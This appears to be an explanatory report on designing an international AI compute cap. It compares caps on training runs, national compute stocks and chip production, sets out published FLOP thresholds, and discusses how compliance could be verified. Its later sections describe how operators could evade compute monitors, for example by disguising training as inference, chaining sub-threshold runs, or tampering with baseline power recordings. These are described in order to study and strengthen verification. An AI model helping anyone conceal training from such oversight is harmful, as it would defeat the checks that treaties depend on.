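# What an international AI compute cap should limit: training runs, national compute stocks or chip production

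## The three quantities and how they are connected

An international AI compute cap is an agreement between states to limit the computing power ("compute") that goes into artificial intelligence. Developers build today's AI systems by training models on very large amounts of data, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Compute is also easier to limit than algorithms and data, which can be copied almost for free. It comes from processors, which are physical objects that few companies can make. They use a great deal of electricity and sit in buildings that inspectors could visit.

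At the end of November 2026, no international agreement to cap AI compute was in force. The most important case in practice is an agreement between the United States, which leads in AI, and China, which trails it. The drafters of any such agreement must first decide what to count. A *run cap* limits the computation used to train one model. A *stock cap* limits the AI compute that a country has installed. A *production cap* limits the AI chips, or the total chip performance, that a country makes or acquires in a year. Simple arithmetic connects these quantities, but not symmetrically. A limit on one may take years to constrain another, or may never do so.

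### Chips and units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. This arithmetic is mostly multiplying and adding numbers in large tables, and an accelerator does many thousands of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese counterpart. Data centres link accelerators into clusters, the largest of which hold 100,000 chips or more.

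Training produces a model. The model starts as a huge set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. The cluster runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone sends a question and the chips compute an answer. Most AI chips can do both, so a limit on chips restricts both training and everyday use.

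The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. The speed of a chip or cluster is the number of operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. People often confuse the two units, but they differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second.

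That peak holds for numbers stored in 16 bits. The same H100 does about twice as many operations per second with less precise 8-bit numbers, so any figure for its speed needs to include the number format. US export rules account for this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100 that is roughly 990 × 16 with 16-bit numbers or 1,980 × 8 with 8-bit numbers, and both come to about 15,800.

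The convenient unit for a whole country is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would match the performance of its installed chips. A million chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 count as 500,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion usually uses peak arithmetic speed, which leaves out other important factors, such as memory. Nvidia's H200 counts the same as the H100 because it does the same arithmetic per second, but it has more memory and faster memory. This helps mostly in inference, where fetching the parameters often takes longer than calculating with them. The difference matters in practice because the H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under US licence in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

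### From production to stock

A country's stock of AI compute changes from one year to the next in a simple way:

Next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + new chips

All the terms should be in H100-equivalents. The equation would still balance if the terms were numbers of chips, but it would not account for new chips usually being faster than the ones they replace.

Take a country with 1 million H100-equivalents that retires a tenth of its stock every year and adds 500,000 (these are round figures for illustration, not estimates of anybody's holdings). After one year it has 1 million − 100,000 + 500,000 = 1.4 million. After two years it has 1.76 million, and after three a little under 2.1 million. If a production cap holds the additions at 500,000 a year, growth slows, because a larger stock means more retirements. It stops at the level where retirements equal additions:

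Long-run stock = yearly additions ÷ share retired each year = 500,000 ÷ 0.1 = 5 million

A production cap therefore also limits the stock, but only in the long run. In this example the stock doubles within three years of the cap's start and takes about thirteen years to reach 4 million. A production cap also does not remove any of the existing stock. Even if additions fell to zero, 59 per cent of the original stock would remain after five years.

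For a single country, "new chips" means the chips it makes plus those it imports, minus those it exports. US export controls already restrict China's imports without China's agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese orders for the H200 had been few because China was building up its own chip industry, which he judged to be "probably many years behind". If he is right about the orders, how fast China's stock grows will depend on its own output, which foreign governments cannot restrict through export licensing.

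Compute can also cross borders without the chips moving. A company in one country can rent time on a cluster in another, in which case the chips count towards the second country's stock but the first country's company uses them. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules in mid-November 2026, partly for this reason, to cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A treaty that counts installed chips by territory would need a rule for rented compute as well.

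### From stock to training runs

The size of a training run follows from the hardware and the time:

Size of a run = chips used × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips achieve, is always well below 100 per cent because chips are idle while data arrive from memory or other chips, and because parts fail. Forty per cent is a reasonable figure for a large, well-run job.

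Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP every second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same number can also be calculated from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word): about two to compute the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 58 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 5.8 × 10^13, again 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

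Under the hardware formula, half as many chips can do the same run in twice the time, so a stock cap limits the size of a run only loosely. A country with only 50,000 H100s could still reach 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP if it kept all of them on one job for 200 days. The strict limit is on the computation available per year. For 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for three and a half runs of that size if the chips do nothing else. In practice, the length of a run is also limited by competition, because a developer who spends two years on one risks finishing a model that rivals have already overtaken. A stock cap therefore makes very large runs slow and costly, but rules out only those that would take longer than any developer is willing to wait.

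A cap on training runs, by contrast, hardly limits compute stocks or chip production. Under an illustrative cap of 10^26 FLOP, the cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in 29 days. Its owner would have to stop that run but could start another the next day, completing about twelve permitted runs a year. The owner could also use the cluster for inference. A trillion-parameter model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so at the same utilisation the cluster could generate up to 20 million tokens a second, although memory limits would lower the real figure. The run cap would allow all of this, and it would not limit buying a second cluster or building another chip factory. It might weaken the commercial case for doing so, but companies would still have reason to buy chips to serve customers and run experiments.

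Chip production limits the future compute stock, and the stock limits which training runs are possible in a given time. A cap on training runs limits neither the stock nor chip production.

### Four ways to set the number

After the parties choose which quantity to cap, they still have to decide how much of it each may have. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and the laggard has 2 million.

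- A *freeze* holds each party at its level on a chosen date, here 10 million and 2 million.
- A *ceiling* is one fixed number that no party may exceed, so that with a ceiling of 10 million the leader stops and the laggard may grow fivefold.
- A *fixed ratio* ties one party's allowance to the other's, so that at 2 to 1 a leader with 10 million permits the laggard 5 million.
- *Headroom* holds the leader where it is and lets the laggard grow to a stated level, say 6 million.

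The effect of a freeze depends on which quantity it limits. A freeze on national compute stocks preserves the leader's advantage, while a freeze on chip production lets both countries' stocks keep growing as long as additions exceed retirements.

### What a cap may be for

People who favour limits on compute have different aims, and the best quantity to count depends on the aim.

One aim is to delay dangerous models. If the danger comes from a few enormous training runs, a run cap limits it directly and leaves ordinary uses of AI alone. But danger may also come from other sources. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, has called for a US–China treaty that would ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own performance, and would open the leading laboratories to monitoring. Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri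 privind siguranța sistemelor*, a Romanian report on his letters to Chinese AI companies, adds that he considers such a treaty unlikely in the near future. His proposal would ban an activity rather than cap compute, but it illustrates a weakness of run caps. An AI system that does AI research could run thousands of small experiments and a great deal of inference, each far below any limit on a single run, so a limit on the total compute available to it would constrain it more than a run cap would.

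Another aim is to keep a balance between rivals. The national compute stock is the natural quantity to limit for this aim, since a country's installed chips determine how much AI work of all kinds it can do, including military work. The US and Chinese governments are furthest apart on this aim. Bessent said that US laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual one. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A country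 in that position has little reason to sign a freeze, but it might sign a ceiling or an agreement with headroom, which the leader would like less.

A cap can also give the parties warning time. They may accept that any limit can fail and ask only that a breach take long enough for the others to notice and respond. That time differs greatly between the quantities. The owner of an existing cluster could cross a run limit of 10^26 FLOP within a month of deciding to. Doubling a national stock takes longer, because somebody must first make and install the chips, unless they already exist in secret. Some warning is possible even without binding limits. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) discusses the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, such as hotlines and exchanges of military information, and observes that once rivals share expectations about each other's behaviour, a departure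 from them can serve as an early signal. As an example of the weakness of voluntary measures, the essay notes that Russia stopped sharing data about its armed forces under one of them in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

All of these aims face the same obstacle. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, describes it as a collective action problem on two levels: companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries cannot because of other countries. This explains well why nobody restrains itself alone, but it is a weaker argument against a treaty, because mutual limits exist to solve this kind of problem, provided each side can check on the other.

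### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but no official account of the talks mentions a limit on compute. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI) and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither includes enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks stressed, and neither would restrain development on either side. In a November speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent spoke of exchanging best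 practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting says so. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes, and Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The two leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

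## Limiting the size of a single training run

A cap on training runs needs clear definitions of "training" and "one model". Developers build a modern model in several stages, often starting from an older model and using data generated by other models, so the compute counted toward the cap depends on how much of that work the rule includes.

### What counts towards the total

Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and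 differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effects. Because no technical boundary separates one run from the next, the drafters of a treaty have to define one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offer a detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a US organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The draft's definition of a training run includes any process that optimises a model's parameters, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers cannot count each operation as only half of a 16-bit one.

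Reinforcement learning still leaves room for dispute over what counts as training, because much of its computation goes into generating attempts rather than adjusting the model's parameters. Suppose a model generates ten attempts at a task and the developer trains it only on the best one. If generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on a token takes six, generation uses 20 operations for every 6 used in training. A rule that counted only the parameter adjustments would miss more than three quarters of the computation.

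Anthony Aguirre uses a much wider definition in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, part of a 2025 essay against building superintelligence. He counts every computation that could have changed the finished model, including data preparation, going back to a point where a human significantly changed the input. This would cover the ten attempts and synthetic data, which is training material that another model wrote. But the public web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, and a developer who collects it cannot know how much computation went into it. It would help to exempt text that provably existed before a cut-off date, set before AI models wrote much of the web.

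Distillation poses a similar problem. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. Aguirre adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos instead recommend adjusting the student's total for the estimated saving. They estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, so a regulator could treat a student that took 10^24 FLOP as if it had taken 10^25. This is cruder, but it works even when the teacher belongs to a competitor that keeps its training compute secret. For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, they estimate a saving of 20 to 76 per cent. At the upper end, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve what otherwise takes 10^25.

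The same authors would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because they estimate that the performance gain becomes statistically significant at about that point. Most fine-tuning would then not be counted, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that it typically uses less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. An exemption like this suits a reporting rule but would be risky in a ban, because a developer could fine-tune a model repeatedly and stay under the threshold each time.

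Aguirre also exempts discarded trials. If a developer trains several models and a human discards all but one, the compute used to train the discarded models does not count towards the remaining model's total. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it leaves out the experiments through which developers learn to train better models.

### Why small runs need a running total

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. The lower limit is mainly for models that already exist. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these had parameters that anyone could download. Downloaded copies can't be recalled, so the draft would let people keep using existing models but treat any further training of them as post-training. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval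 from US and Chinese inspectors, while smaller ones would not.

The draft's definitions and its article on training apply these limits to each run. Read literally, they would let a developer take an old model and post-train it ten times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time and starting from the parameters that the previous run produced. Every run stays below the limit of 10^23, but together they use 9 × 10^23, nine times the limit. Inspectors would have to approve each of these runs and could refuse. But a hundred runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP would need no approval and would add up to almost 10^24. On 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored sites, the hundred runs would take about two years at full speed. A bigger cluster in a monitored site would finish much sooner, and although inspectors might notice the pattern, each run would be legal.

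A cumulative count closes this gap by attaching the total to the model instead of the run:

Model's total = total of the model it started from + this run + computation spent on its data

Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-trains it repeatedly, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. The total would reach 9.6 × 10^23 after the fourth round and 1.05 × 10^24 after the fifth, which would exceed the limit of 10^24. For models older than the treaty, only training done after it took effect would count, but the limit would be 10^23, so the second round would already be illegal. Developers can also train several copies of a model separately and average their parameters, and the total should then include the training of every copy. Keeping these totals requires records that stay with a model when it changes hands, and such records may not exist for models that anyone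 can download.

### Where the proposals set the limit

Published proposals for a ban set the threshold anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. The cluster in the earlier example, 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, would reach the lowest threshold in seven hours and the highest in more than nine months.

At the low end, Miotti, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), and Scher and colleagues both chose 10^24. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for dangerous training and gives 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, lists that figure as a ban. It also lists a ban at 10^27 in *A Narrow Path* (2025), a later plan by Miotti and others.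 Aguirre argues for the same number in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*.

| Proposal | Ban above | Lower tier and other limits | Time to reach the ban on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Regulation above 10^21 | 7 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as Koopmanschap and Barten read it | None listed | 3 days |
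| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 | 9½ months |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | Reporting above 10^25; running speed of at most 10^20 FLOP/s | 9½ months |

Proposed limits differ largely because their proponents want to stop different things and want different degrees of certainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the team behind the Scher draft, explains that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Better algorithms will also make a run of 10^24 FLOP more productive by the time an agreement takes effect, which the team imagines happening in one to two years. The team therefore set the limit below models it does not yet consider dangerous, though it still calls the number a gamble. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the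 art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost roughly a million dollars at the time, so the ban would affect far more than the richest companies.

Aguirre has the narrower aim of preventing a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that, unless the cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent general AI that could seriously disrupt society. He would handle those systems through strict legal liability and safety regulation, which lets him set the cap much higher. *A Narrow Path* likewise has a licensing tier below its ban. Miotti's earlier draft treaty also has regulation below its limit, but its ban covers possession and use as well, so at 10^24 it would outlaw many models that people already rely on.

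Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had one of the largest known training runs. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP would have allowed a run up to twice that size, while a ban above 10^24 would have stopped Grok 4's training after 0.2 per cent of the computation. Larger runs may have taken place since, but the leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use.

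Unlike a cap, the compute thresholds that governments have written into law trigger duties without forbidding any training run. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. About 20 models appeared to exceed that threshold at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, who also note that the Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP and, separately, any fine-tuning of them with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

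Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, defend such thresholds as a filter that selects models for further scrutiny, not as an end in themselves. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, a filter leads to some unnecessary testing, while a ban prevents anyone from having the model. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, other laws can still cover it under the filter approach, but a treaty that consists only of a ban has no other way to address it. Run size may therefore be a good enough measure for the EU's purpose but not for a treaty's.

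### How well run size tracks capability

The case for counting FLOP rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute, data and parameters. But these laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, which by itself is weak evidence of whether it can design a weapon or do AI research. They also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that both are improving quickly. Negotiators therefore cannot use the laws to determine which capabilities will arrive at which number of FLOP.

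A more capable model does not always need a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than the less capable GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from extra post-training, especially reinforcement learning, than from a larger round of pre-training. Epoch expected total training compute to rise again as post-training grew. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a wider shift in which reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while it runs have become more important relative to pre-training, which still matters.

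This evidence counts most against a cap set at the size of today's largest run. If a treaty had frozen run size at the level of GPT-4.5, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have blocked both models. Today's largest run is therefore a poor place to set the limit, even if negotiators only want to stop models from getting better than today's best.

Epoch AI also estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. Most of the company's research and development compute went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training runs of the models it released. A run cap applies to each experiment separately, and nearly all of them are small. Under Aguirre's rule for discarded trials, the experiments would not count towards the final model either. A company that reached the cap could therefore continue most of its research and look for ways to get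 more out of each permitted run.

### Inference as a substitute for training

A developer can also improve results without further training by using more compute each time the model runs (inference). The model can reason longer before it answers, produce many answers and choose the best, or work as an agent that uses software tools and checks its progress over many steps. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US order covers inference. He suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more inference, but he does not measure this.

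Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than the most economical amount usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They add that these savings hold only within certain limits and that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure them, so the figures are rough. If they are approximately right, a model trained just under a cap of 10^24 could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26.

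Saving training compute this way requires extra inference for every answer. A model with 100 billion parameters that took 10^24 FLOP to train needs about 10^14 FLOP for an ordinary answer of 500 tokens, or a quarter of a second on one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation. With a thousand times more inference, an answer needs 10^17 FLOP and takes about four minutes. Ten million such answers would use as much compute as the whole training run. This makes the method expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but not for a government or laboratory that wants to solve a limited number of very hard problems. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could produce about 35 million of these answers a day, if memory did not slow it down.

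Aguirre responds by limiting inference as well. His cap of 10^27 FLOP covers all the computation behind any output of a model, and he adds a maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s for an AI system in operation. That speed is generous, since it equals the peak performance of about 100,000 H100s, enough for the 100-billion-parameter model to write 500 million tokens a second. A speed limit would also be hard to enforce between states. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen already have some basis in commercial products. But he rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the main concern in a treaty between the United States and China.

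### The case for a run cap and the case against it

Supporters of a run cap can point out that it applies to the step that creates a new and possibly dangerous model, while other rules apply only once the model exists. A limit on capabilities would be more direct, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. A developer can calculate in advance how many FLOP a run will use, so it is hard to break the limit by accident. A run cap also lets people keep using existing models and lets companies keep their chips.

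Whether a cap spares ordinary use depends on how high it is set, though. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop companies from training commercial models that cost a few million dollars, most of them harmless. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The cap would then block fewer harmless models, but each exception would give the parties something new to argue about.

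Evidence that capability can rise without a record-size training run counts against the cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Possible responses are to set the limit low enough to leave a margin or to revise it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts lower the limit when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed.

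A regulator can revise a compute limit more easily than two rival governments can. The European Commission can change the EU threshold by itself. In the Scher draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a limit at once if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Either government would have a strong reason to refuse if its companies had just found a way to build better models under the old limit.

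Revising a training limit cannot address a model that already exists and becomes dangerous when someone gives it enough inference compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their current framework concentrates on training, and that governments will have to control inference too if developers train an AI that can cause catastrophic harm through inference. They see this as a reason to act early, but anyone who thinks such models already exist has a reason to limit chips.

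A low limit is also harder to enforce, because the clusters that could break it are smaller and much easier to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about a month on only 1,000 H100s, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 100,000 H100s to finish in the same time.

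## Checking that no run exceeds the limit

A data centre has no meter that shows the size of a training run, and its machines look the same whether they are training one enormous model, training fifty small ones or answering customers' questions. An inspector therefore has to work out what the chips have been doing from other evidence, much of which the operator has good reasons to keep secret.

In most proposals, the operator declares every job, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the unconfirmed chip-hours must be too few for a forbidden run. The lower the cap, the larger the share inspectors must confirm. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 69 million chip-hours, so inspectors can rule it out by confirming a little over 92 per cent of the total. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses only 0.7 million, so they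 must confirm more than 99.9 per cent to rule it out.

Accounts that exact are unrealistic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a job that needs 10^25 FLOP on paper may take 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could falsely claim to be repeating calculations and use the chip time for something else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that some compute will go unexplained and restrict their methods to jobs that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s perform roughly 10^25 FLOP in three months, so these methods suit a cap at or above that level much better than the cap of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose.

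### What is visible from outside the chips

Inspectors can begin by counting the chips, comparing serial numbers with the declaration and installing cameras to make sure that nobody removes or rewires anything. These steps reveal little beyond the size and layout of the site, but they prove only that the chips are there.

Electricity use is also informative, since a site that draws almost no power is not training anything. High consumption is harder to interpret because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation and other heavy scientific computing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a detector for the regular rhythm that training steps produce in a whole site's power draw, but the work uses simulated data.

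Researchers have distinguished training from inference by measuring the power draw of single chips. Each training step ends with a parameter update, which inference lacks. During the update, the chip mostly moves data to and from memory, so it briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it.

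Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways that a dishonest operator might use, such as slowing it down or running inference between the training steps. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth, which was the hardest to detect, mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The classifier caught 48 to 88 per cent of those recordings, and at least 98 per cent once the researchers added a rule that detects the dip in power during the update.

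The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. At the upper end, a run takes more than three times as long, which would deter most companies but perhaps not a government. The experiment also covered only four disguises on one chip, and a government could spend years looking for others.

Scher and Thiergart suggested a check that does not require inspectors to anticipate disguises. Inspectors briefly read the operator's code and record the power draw of approved work. After that they no longer need the code, and they investigate whenever the power draw departs from the recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in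 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large run should trigger.

The weak point is the recording of approved work that sets the alarm threshold. Kimpson's recording was about 28 minutes long. When he added 90 seconds of training to it, the monitor completely missed one run in which training shared the chip with inference. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. They can therefore trust the check only as far as they are confident that they saw the real code on the day of the recording.

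Operators may object to the probes as well. Gargiulo and Kulp mention that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the architecture and parameters of models. The parties would therefore have to agree on which measurements may leave the building.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the computation went into generating attempts. The operator can put this work on separate chips. Those chips do inference and never update a parameter, so their power draw looks like that of other chips doing inference.

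Neither H200 experiment included reinforcement learning. Even a perfect classifier would leave most of a reinforcement learning run out of the count, because it would correctly label the chips generating attempts as running inference. If the treaty counts generated attempts towards the cap, inspectors need to know where the generated text went. They could learn this from the declared training data, traffic between the generating and training chips, or staff, but not from power measurements.

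### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Inspectors can also make a large training run impractical, instead of trying to recognise it, by limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips. Large runs usually divide the chips into groups that each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every batch, the groups average their corrections to the model, which requires very fast links. Inference does not require them, because a group that answers questions only has to receive and send text.

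Scher and Thiergart compared the bandwidth needed for training and inference with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters that trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. Each batch took about 6.2 seconds, after which every group had to send and receive about 810 gigabytes, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, the same group would need only about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

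Developers can narrow this gap by having groups train alone for many steps before they exchange corrections, and by compressing what the groups send. Scher and Thiergart assumed that each method would cut the data sent a hundredfold, which together would reduce the requirement to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggested a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which would still make such a run about a hundred times slower. An operator could instead give each group a few layers of the model and pass intermediate results from group to group. They estimated that this would process about 1,250 tokens per second even with heavy compression, which is 1/2,000 of the rate in Llama's actual training.

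A link this slow would need 75 days to load the Llama model into a group of chips. The proposal therefore allows an occasional fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. This exception would not help much with ordinary training. Two days is enough time for about 28,000 of Llama's training steps, while groups trained alone for only 125 to 500 steps in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cited.

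Link limits would constrain reinforcement learning less, because generated attempts are text and fit through the slow link. The operator could use the fast connection to give the generating chips new parameters every two days. A small unrestricted cluster could do the updates while many restricted groups produced the attempts. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that link limits would not stop inference that produces training data, and that the limits could become ineffective if such inference came to account for most of the compute used in training.

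Inspectors can verify link limits by checking the network equipment and watching it with cameras, without ever seeing code, data or parameters. The parties could probably introduce the limits within two years, mostly with existing technology. Hidden radio links are one risk, since researchers have trained a model with 1 billion parameters over connections of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone. Each group might therefore need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The limits would also restrict legitimate services that generate images or video, which take up far more bandwidth than text.

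### Logs from the chips and re-runs of declared work

Power and network checks can show what kind of work a chip does, but not how many FLOP went into a particular model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the starting point for much of the later research, describes the main design for checking that. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model held in the chip's memory and store a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. The operator would keep a full record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read their stored hashes and ask the operator for the record of the run that produced each one.

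A single hash from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors need to examine only a sample of chips. Suppose a country has 1 million H100s and each saves a copy every ten days on average. Shavit's formula then gives the number of chips to inspect each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a year-long run:

| Cap | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 76,000 |
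| 10^26 FLOP | about 760 |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 75 |

These figures apply to runs of at least twice the cap, because copies from the permitted part of a run are not evidence of a violation. They also assume that chips work at peak speed. At realistic speeds, a run would occupy more chips and be easier to catch. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could police runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

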